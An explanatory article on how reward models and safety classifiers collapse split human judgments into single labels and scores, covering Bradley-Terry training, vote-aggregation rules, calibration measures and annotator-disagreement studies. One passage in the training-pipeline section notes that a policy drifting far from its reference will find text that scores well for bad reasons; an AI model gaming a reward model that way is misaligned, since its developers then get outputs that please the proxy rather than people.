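# How reward models and safety classifiers reduce human judgments to single scores and labels

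## The training pipeline and what calibration means

Companies that build language models rely on people to judge which of two answers is better and which content is harmful, because no automatic test settles either question. For the first, they mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers a model has written and further training makes the model more likely to write the kind they chose. For the second, they train a safety classifier, or guard model, a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe. People often disagree on both questions, but training usually keeps only one verdict per case, so a model can end up more certain than the people who supplied the judgments. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Statements to which a calibrated model gives a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the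 time.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook whose current version dates from November 2026, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with the same question about Germany instead of answering. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on sample answers before introducing comparisons between answers.

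Later work built on the recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people who judge prompts or responses for training data. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking produced six to 36 preference pairs. Each pair went into the training data as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Two annotators agreed about 73% of the time, which the paper calls quite high. Researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed with each other at the same rate, so carelessness among the contractors is not the obvious explanation for the disagreements.

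The next step is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the first response's score minus the second's, called the reward margin, represents the log odds that an annotator prefers the first response to the second. Both the scores and the annotators' judgments are relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong.

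In the last step the language model itself, now called the policy, writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward responses with high scores. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that drifts far enough will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

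maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it. Each response the policy writes contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and KL is the average of these values. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, so its reward falls by about 2.3β. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to get a higher score.

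By 2026, preference training is one stage among several. Much of the newer reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so a program can assign the reward without human votes. According to Lambert, preference training is mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, and many use a model as the annotator. Neither change recovers the lost votes, because the usual training example is still a pair with one winner.

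### Where safety classifiers sit

An operator can run a safety classifier on the user's prompt before the chat model answers, on the response before the user sees it, or on both. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, describes several current classifiers that judge text against a list of risk categories. *ExpGuard* (2026) includes the instructions for one such classifier. They list thirteen categories, from violence and incitement to harmful misinformation, and then require an answer of either "safe" or "unsafe", with no option for doubtful cases. Some classifiers return more detail, but researchers who compare them tend to reduce it to the same two labels. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, converts the category decisions of a classifier named ShieldGemma to "safe" or "unsafe" before scoring them.

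Classifiers also supply a training signal for chat models. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard classifiers on 1.19 million labeled prompts and responses, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat model trained with the classifier's verdicts as part of its reward. A disputed safety label can therefore affect both what a user is allowed to see and how the chat model learns to answer.

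### Two disputed judgments on their way through

Suppose a user writes: "I have a job offer in another city and my partner doesn't want to move. What should I do?" Response A recommends declining the offer and gives reasons. Response B recommends nothing and lists questions for the couple to discuss. Three of five annotators choose A and two choose B. This pair is a diverging preference, meaning that annotators chose different responses.

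Now suppose another user asks how to open an ordinary door lock without the key. Three of five annotators think of burglars and mark the request unsafe. The other two think of people locked out of their own homes and mark it safe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives "how to kill a mosquito" as an example of a harmless prompt with unsafe-looking words. A classifier may well mislabel that prompt, but people would hardly disagree about it as they do about the lock request.

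The rating form is the first place these splits can lose information. Lambert shows two common scales, a five-point one from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point one with no tie. Annotators can record a slight preference for A on either scale. But in the early work with the eight-point scale, as in other projects, reward model training used only which response the annotator preferred, not how strongly. The InstructGPT form recorded harm in even less detail. Annotators rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but answered only yes or no to whether a response contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

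Aggregation comes next. A developer who takes the majority turns the job-offer votes into "A is better" and the lock votes into "unsafe". Each of these is a hard label, a single category with no record of doubt or dissent. A soft label would keep the shares: 60% A and 40% B, or 60% unsafe and 40% safe. (If only one annotator ever saw the pair, there was no split to keep.)

The reward model's output can lose further information. It gives response A a single number, and a middling score could mean that everybody finds the response acceptable or that half the annotators love it and half dislike it. Training then optimizes the policy for that number. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, note that a reward attaches to a single response, not to a distribution of responses, so a policy maximizes its expected reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. If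 A scores slightly above B, the best policy without the KL penalty writes A every time.

The last loss of information about the lock request happens at the decision threshold. A classifier may assign the request a 0.6 probability of being unsafe. If the operator blocks everything above 0.5, the user gets the same refusal as someone whose request scored 0.99.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers can measure whether any of this leaves a model overconfident, meaning that its confidence is higher than its share of right answers, or underconfident, meaning the reverse. The two standard measures both need a confidence for each prediction and a verdict on whether the prediction was right. The confidence may come from the probabilities that the model computes for its words or from a statement such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion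 in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here are ten invented predictions in three groups:

| Predictions (confidence, result) | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
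|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 right, 0.65 wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 right, 0.75 wrong, 0.85 right, 0.85 right | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.92 right, 0.94 right, 0.96 wrong, 0.98 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

ECE = (2/10 × 0.10) + (4/10 × 0.05) + (4/10 × 0.20) = 0.12

Confidence exceeds accuracy in every group, so this model is overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. But ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. Splitting the middle row into the two predictions at 0.75 and the two at 0.85 raises it from 0.12 to 0.18 without changing any prediction.

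ECE also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model got seven of the ten right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had reported 0.7 every time. Another model might report 1.0 for five answers, all of them right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of them right. Its ECE would also be zero, but its scores would be far more useful because they would show which answers were more likely to be right.

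The Brier score distinguishes the two models. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The model that always reports 0.7 gets 0.21, and the more discriminating one gets 0.12. The ten predictions in the table get 0.22, and the single miss at 0.96 accounts for about two fifths of that. The choice of measure matters for guard models too, since *Safety Reconstructed* reports classifiers with nearly equal scores for correct labeling but clearly different Brier scores.

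Developers rarely publish either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Right about the fact, wrong about the people

Both measures depend on what counts as right, which can mean two things for human judgments. Calibration to correctness is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Calibration to the vote share is the agreement between a predicted probability and the share of people who give that judgment. Suppose a user asks whether the Earth is round, and two responses both answer yes, one in a single sentence and the other with a page of evidence. If 60% of people prefer the short response, a model can rightly give 99% to "the Earth is round", but 99% would be far too high for "people prefer the short response", which should get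 60%.

Confusing the two can make a perfect predictor of human judgment look poorly calibrated. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 100 annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other in each of roughly 1,500 pairs. It tested an ideal classifier that output the exact vote shares, measuring ECE in the usual way, with the majority answer as the truth. The classifier's top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75%, giving an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier with 74% accuracy had an ECE of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the ideal one. A safety classifier that gave the lock request a 0.6 probability of being unsafe would likewise look underconfident when scored against the hard label "unsafe".

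Wagner and Abend object to treating the vote share as the target. They argue that the proportion of people who choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. They cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat, and a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give that idea a 10% chance. The objection is surely right for the shape of the Earth, but Baan and colleagues make their case for tasks that have no real correct label, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

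When a question does have a true answer, the vote share usually understates the probability that the majority answer is correct. Suppose a factual question has two equally likely answers, and five annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently. After a 3–2 vote, the majority answer is 70% likely to be correct, though its vote share is 60%. After a 4–1 vote, it is 93% likely to be correct, though its share is 80%. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found that vote shares read as probabilities were also underconfident across 39 datasets of human labels with known answers, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 12%.

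The right number for a 3–2 split therefore depends on what the annotators disagree about. The job-offer pair probably has no correct answer, so the number to predict is the share of people who prefer A. For the lock request, the right number depends on the operator's written policy. If the policy settles whether such advice is allowed, two or three of the annotators misread it, and the five votes are weak evidence about the correct label. If the policy leaves the matter open, a classifier should aim for the share of people who would call the request unsafe. Five votes give only a rough estimate of that share, since a population divided exactly in half would produce a 3–2 split, in one direction or the other, 62.5% of the time.

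## From several annotators' votes to one preference label

Most preference pairs get fewer than five votes. HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, has one annotator per prompt. So does PRISM, for which 1,500 people made about 27,000 comparisons (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). With only one vote, nobody can tell whether a surprising choice was a mistake, a minority preference or the choice almost anyone would have made.

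### Rules for merging votes

NVIDIA used one annotator per response for its first HelpSteer dataset and several for the next. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each response on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, and removed the pair if even those were more than two points apart. About half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the first public version gave only average scores, and argues that developers should release every annotator's judgment, as courts publish dissents alongside a binding majority ruling.

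The annotators also compared the two responses directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how their votes became one label. Annotators marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, scored from −3 to 3. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The team averaged the three most similar scores for each pair and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. It discarded the 10% of pairs whose three scores spanned more than two points and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed the same rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for a dataset of 40,476 pairs. They took a wide spread as a sign that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something.

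Together, these rules ensure that the three kept votes for every pair that reaches training favor the same response. The scale has no zero, so three scores within two points of each other can disagree about the winner only if they are a mix of 1s and −1s, and then their average rounds to zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3 and found that the votes behind each label agreed with its direction 100% of the time, except where the label was a tie.

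Suppose the five annotators of the job-offer pair gave scores of −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favor response A. The training label then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Training label |
|---|---|
| One annotator, picked at random | A (60% of the time) or B (40%) |
| Majority vote | A |
| Average of all five, rounded | None, since −0.4 rounds to a tie |
| Average of the three closest, rounded | A, by a clear "better" |
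| Unanimous pairs only | None |
| Vote share | 60% A, 40% B |

The result also depends on the number of annotators. If three people score a pair −1, −1 and 1, NVIDIA's rules discard it. If five people are just as mildly divided and score it −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1, the rules label it "A is slightly better", with no record of the disagreement.

The Allen Institute for AI used a simpler method for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. Two crowdworkers and two people with relevant expertise judged each pair, and they could declare a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on this data, describes the official label as a majority vote between the two responses. It ignores ties, which make up about 26% of the annotations, and trains on one sampled vote of the four per pair, to imitate the usual way of collecting preference data. A majority vote also needs a rule for even splits,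 which can occur when only two people vote. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the experts' majority with the crowdworkers' and found that they chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for splits within each group.

Most of these labels merge "slightly better" with "much better", which discards information about how far to trust a vote. In the HelpSteer3 audit, when all the other annotators of a pair agreed, the remaining annotator was more likely to side with them if their preference was stronger. NVIDIA also raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 91.5% to 92.7% by giving strong preferences more weight in training. But the strength of a preference depends partly on who recruits the annotators. In HelpSteer3, one contractor's annotators mostly chose "better" for one side or the other, while a second contractor's clustered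 around a tie. NVIDIA suspects that training by the first contractor may explain the difference, though the second group also had easier prompts.

Forbidding ties has a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. NVIDIA did it to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, and it did bring out real distinctions. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But a forced choice can't record that both answers are fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so naming one winner would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted.

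The study presents this as evidence of coexisting cultural frames, such as dating Malaysia's independence to 1957 or to 1963. The 79% alone is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted about 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, around 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers.

### How often annotators disagree

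In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined and released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those on pairs that NVIDIA had removed. They believe the work, which first appeared in 2024, is the first study of disagreement between annotators in general preference data. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses, unless everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

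The two rates are not quite comparable. MultiPref's annotators compared responses side by side, whereas for HelpSteer2 the study inferred each person's preference from the difference between their two helpfulness ratings. Both rates also leave out pairs on which people disagreed only mildly, so the share of pairs with any opposing votes must be at least as high.

The usual summary of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

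κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The weighted version used here squares the distance between two judgments, so a gap of four steps counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. By this measure, MultiPref's annotators disagreed about 73% as much as they would have if their answers had been shuffled.

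NVIDIA reports much higher figures for its finished datasets. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 on the raw votes, 0.843 after the team kept the three closest votes and removed pairs with a wide spread, and 0.878 after it also removed the zeros. The later figures mostly measure the effect of the filtering, because keeping the most similar votes can create agreement from noise. If five people flip coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three most similar results would produce perfect agreement.

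Using expert annotators doesn't eliminate disagreement. Jha found that MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the experts' label still differed from the crowdworkers' 23.6% of the time, and on 9.2% of pairs the two groups chose opposite winners. Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound because these are the easier pairs.

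All such rates depend on which answers people get to compare. Annotators who see two near-identical answers can't reveal a disagreement about values, however many of them vote. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values people wanted answers to reflect. But when a typical model wrote four answers to the same prompt, only about 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%. Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Even so, if 60% of people prefer an answer, an estimate of that share from ten votes will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

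### Taste, interpretation or error

Zhang, Wang and their co-authors also studied why people disagree. They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. As a check, three team members labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
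| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words and the other 53, and it is easy to see why people would split. A HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes what such a server is like, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. (MultiPref includes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, which helps explain why refusals feature so heavily there.)

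The study concludes from this that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of them. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which one annotator may notice and another miss. No category covers an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked without thinking. The researchers identified the causes by examining disputed pairs, but almost any two responses differ in length or layout, and the taxonomy includes no comparable figures for pairs on which everyone agreed. The samples are also small, and even with 100 pairs, a figure of 24% has a margin of error of about eight points. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of just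 under 0.6.

A more direct test is to ask the same person twice, since a stable taste should produce the same answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. Ten people are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the result fits the audit of HelpSteer3 and suggests that many mild disagreements come partly from each person's own inconsistency.

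Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered political questions and, months later, gave answers unrelated to their first, apparently because they had no opinion to begin with. Preference annotators may do the same on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, although the researchers accept that many ordinary comparisons of answers reflect stable views. They also distinguish noise from weak preference. An annotator who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a real leaning, and training on it can be reasonable, but a choice that follows the wording of the question or the order of the responses reflects the design of the annotation form.

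Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret the instructions differently, not because their tastes differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both would give the same answer a week later, so a repeat test would not catch the problem, but clearer instructions might help. They may have helped NVIDIA with HelpSteer2, where kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the company clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the closest ratings. Because NVIDIA did all three, we can't tell how much the clearer guidelines contributed.

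So a good deal of the disagreement is probably not just error, particularly where people have strong and opposite preferences. We don't know exactly how much, and the "over 75%" figure doesn't measure the share of dissenting votes that express a lasting preference.

### What a majority vote does to a 60–40 split

Suppose the disagreement over the job-offer pair is a matter of taste: 60% of a large population prefers response A, and a developer asks five people at random. A wins if three, four or five of them choose it:

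P(A wins) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Across thousands of pairs that divide people 60–40, majority labels from five people would favor the more popular response 68% of the time, and labels from 101 people about 98% of the time. Hiring more annotators therefore moves the labels further from the actual 60–40 split. The distortion is larger for somewhat clearer majorities, since a response that 75% of people prefer wins a five-person vote 90% of the time.

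If 60% of people prefer one response to another, a single vote from a randomly chosen person is a very noisy label, since it disagrees with the majority 40% of the time. But it is an unbiased estimate of the split, because over many similar pairs the more popular response wins about 60% of the single votes.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and a label for A counts as 1 and a label for B as 0. The average squared distance from the true share of 0.6 is then 0.24 for a single vote, 0.22 for a five-person majority label, and 0.048 for the share of those five votes that went to A. A developer who pays five people and records only the winner therefore learns barely more about the split than one vote would show. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the majority label as standard practice and train on the share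 instead, as does *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

Discarding disputed pairs adds a further bias. Suppose three people judge each 60–40 pair and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones. That removes 72% of the pairs, and the more popular response wins 77% of those that remain. NVIDIA's filter is more complex, but it biases the labels in the same direction.

All of this assumes that the 60% reflects people's preferences. If instead one response is correct and each annotator has a 60% chance of identifying it, the same calculation shows that a majority vote raises the share of correct labels from 60% to 68%.

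### Does aggregation pay?

Some votes are careless, and collecting only one vote per pair gives no protection against them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 26% of pairs. A GPT-4 model used as a second judge agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Some of the human choices in that second group were probably mistakes or close calls, which more votes would have exposed, but a bias shared by the two models could produce the same pattern.

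Besides taking a majority vote, dataset builders can guard against carelessness by checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators who failed such a check, which changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in their analysis. A consistency check can keep a considered minority view, whereas NVIDIA's rule, which compares each vote with other people's votes, removes it along with careless clicks. The check requires some repeated or equivalent questions, which most preference datasets lack.

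Cost is a better reason to collect one vote per pair than to reduce several votes to a majority label. HelpSteer2 needed about 1,000 annotators, compared with 200 for its predecessor, and the same money could have bought single votes on several times as many pairs. Once a developer has paid for several votes, recording the share each response received costs almost nothing extra.

NVIDIA's results partly support the claim that aggregated labels give a clearer signal. The same base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, both of which have one annotator per item. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and more varied responses, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the extra annotators. RewardBench also marks one response as better in every task, so it doesn't measure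 whether a model has lost information about disagreement.

Zhang, Wang and their co-authors ran a cleaner comparison. They trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual vote from the same pairs, then tested how well each predicted annotators' choices on 500 held-out pairs. The model trained on majority labels scored 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for the model trained on individual votes. Differences this small could be due to chance, so aggregation didn't hurt the model's ability to pick the preferred response and may have helped slightly. But this measure depends only on which response gets the higher score, so a model could do well on it while giving a 3–2 split as large a reward margin as a unanimous vote.

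## How a reward model turns comparisons into one score

The method used to convert comparisons into scores during training determines whether a 3–2 split produces a smaller reward margin than a unanimous vote. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It makes a specific assumption about why people's choices vary.

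### From noisy choices to a reward margin

Fang and colleagues derive the formula from a person who compares two responses. The value that the person sees in each response is its score, r, plus some random noise:

value of A = r(A) + noise on A

value of B = r(B) + noise on B

The person picks the response with the higher value. They therefore pick A whenever the noise on B minus the noise on A is less than r(A) − r(B), which is the reward margin, z. The derivation assumes that each noise term is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, so the probability that it falls below z is:

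P(A preferred to B) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Lambert presents an equivalent version without the noise, in which each response has a positive strength, e^r, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A response with 1.5 times the strength of the other wins 60% of the time.

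The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave them unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The noise also has the same spread for every response, so the formula can't represent how much people's reactions to a particular response differ. A split vote can show up only as a smaller difference between the scores.

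Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. At each token (a word or part of a word), a language model produces a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next token. For a reward model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a single score. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the head usually uses the list at the final token, after the model has processed the whole response.

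In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, that list has 4,096 entries, and the head reduces them to one number. Some of the entries may well reflect features that people tend to disagree about, such as the response's length or whether it refuses the request. But the head can use that information only to raise or lower the score. It also scores each response separately, so A's score doesn't depend on which response A is compared with.

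### Where training stops

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to what annotators chose. Let c be the label for a pair. A hard label sets c to 1 if A won and 0 if B won, while a soft label sets it to the share of annotators who chose A. The loss for the pair is:

loss = −c × ln σ(z) − (1 − c) × ln(1 − σ(z))

The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the margin grows, determines what training does to the margin. The derivative of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of ln(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Substituting both gives:

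gradient = −c × (1 − σ(z)) + (1 − c) × σ(z) = σ(z) − c

This is simply the predicted preference minus the label. Training widens the margin in favor of A when the gradient is negative and narrows it when the gradient is positive. Here is what happens to the job-offer pair, on which three of five annotators chose A:

| Margin z | Predicted preference for A | Gradient with hard label (c = 1) | Gradient with soft label (c = 0.6) |
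|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.12 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | +0.393 |

With the soft label, training stops at a margin of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, where σ(z) = 0.6. If the margin overshoots, the gradient changes sign and narrows it again. With the hard label, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always reduces the loss a little more.

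In practice, margins stay finite because training ends. Fang and colleagues, for example, make only one or two passes through the data, apply a mild penalty on large weights and keep the version of the model that does best on held-out pairs. These settings limit the margins on all pairs alike, regardless of how many annotators disagreed with a label.

Opposing labels on similar pairs also limit the margin. Suppose the model gives ten similar pairs the same margin, z, and each pair has one vote, with six for A and four for B. The ten gradients add up to 10σ(z) − 6, which is zero when the predicted preference for A is 60%. Hard labels can therefore produce the same margin as soft ones, provided that the minority's votes are still in the data. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove more generally that any two labeling schemes that match the population's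 vote share on average have the same expected loss.

Majority labels don't meet that condition, because they favor the more popular response too often. Over many similar pairs that split people 60–40, majority labels from five people push the score margin toward 0.77 instead of 0.41, and majority labels from 101 people push it toward 3.9.

The equivalence between single votes and vote shares holds for the average over unlimited data, but most pairs in a real dataset have no near-duplicates, and a large model can partly memorize each one. A stray vote for B then widens the margin in B's favor on that pair, with no similar pairs to offset it. Liu and colleagues prove that finer-grained labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on five-level labels were more accurate than those trained on binary labels, on both familiar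 and new kinds of data. Including some ties also helped, with the total number of training pairs unchanged. A tie has a label of 0.5, so it pulls the margin toward zero, but a system that accepts only winners has to discard it.

### Two meanings of a small margin

Suppose training works perfectly and the job-offer pair gets its margin of 0.405. That margin could come from a population in which everyone finds the two responses about equally good and would pick A 60% of the time, or from one in which 60% of people firmly want a recommendation and 40% firmly want questions to discuss. Fang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as absorbing disagreement by shrinking the margin, but a small margin doesn't show whether people disagree or are each nearly indifferent.

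The difference matters when there is a third response. Let A* be response A with one clumsy sentence fixed, and suppose that 95% of people prefer A* to A. If people had found A and B about equally good, the fix could easily lead most of them to prefer A* to B. But a smoother recommendation won't change the minds of people who want questions instead, so in the divided population, A* should still beat B by only about 60% to 40%.

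The Bradley-Terry model can't produce that result, because its margins add up:

margin of A* over A = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

margin of A over B = ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41

margin of A* over B ≈ 3.35, a predicted preference of 97%

A minor edit would turn a 60–40 split into a nearly unanimous vote. If the training data included all three comparisons from the divided population, no set of scores could fit them all, and training would settle on compromise scores that got at least one comparison wrong. Soft labels don't help here because the calculation already uses exact vote shares.

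Part of the problem is the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone aren't enough to identify which types of annotator exist or how common each type is. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. Asking the same people again would also help, because people with firm preferences would repeat their answers more often than people who were nearly indifferent. Few preference datasets include such rankings or repeated questions.

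### Margins on agreed and disputed pairs

In principle, then, a reward model trained on vote shares should at least give disputed pairs small margins, even if it gives them to near-ties too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens, using their two kinds of reward model, one trained on majority labels and the other on every individual vote. They had built both from Llama 3 8B. For each held-out pair, they computed the predicted preference for whichever response the model scored higher, so the figure can't fall below 0.5. These are the averages on MultiPref:

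| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner (nobody chose the other response) | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Agreed tie (most annotators called it a tie) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 |

The model trained on majority labels gave slightly larger margins, on average, to pairs that divided people than to pairs they agreed on. Training on all votes lowered both averages by more than a tenth but left them almost equal. Both models gave clearly smaller margins to ties, so they had learned something about which responses are similar in quality, but they gave disputed pairs about the same margins as clear wins.

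Training on all votes made the model's confidence more realistic on average. Both models matched about 65% of individual annotators' choices, but across agreed and diverging pairs, the majority-label model's predictions averaged about 79%, while the all-votes model's averaged about 67%. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures may cover a different mix of pairs, but it suggests that keeping the dissenting votes removed most of the overconfidence. However, the all-votes model's predictions did not distinguish agreed pairs from diverging ones.

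The researchers also tested whether a small margin predicts that people will disagree about a pair. For this test, they counted a pair as disputed only if each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. They measured the prediction with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

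| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | not tested |

Every score is below 0.5. Skywork and Nemotron were among the strongest public reward models at the time, so the small size of the researchers' own models doesn't explain the failure. (The team didn't test those two on HelpSteer2 because their developers had trained them on it.)

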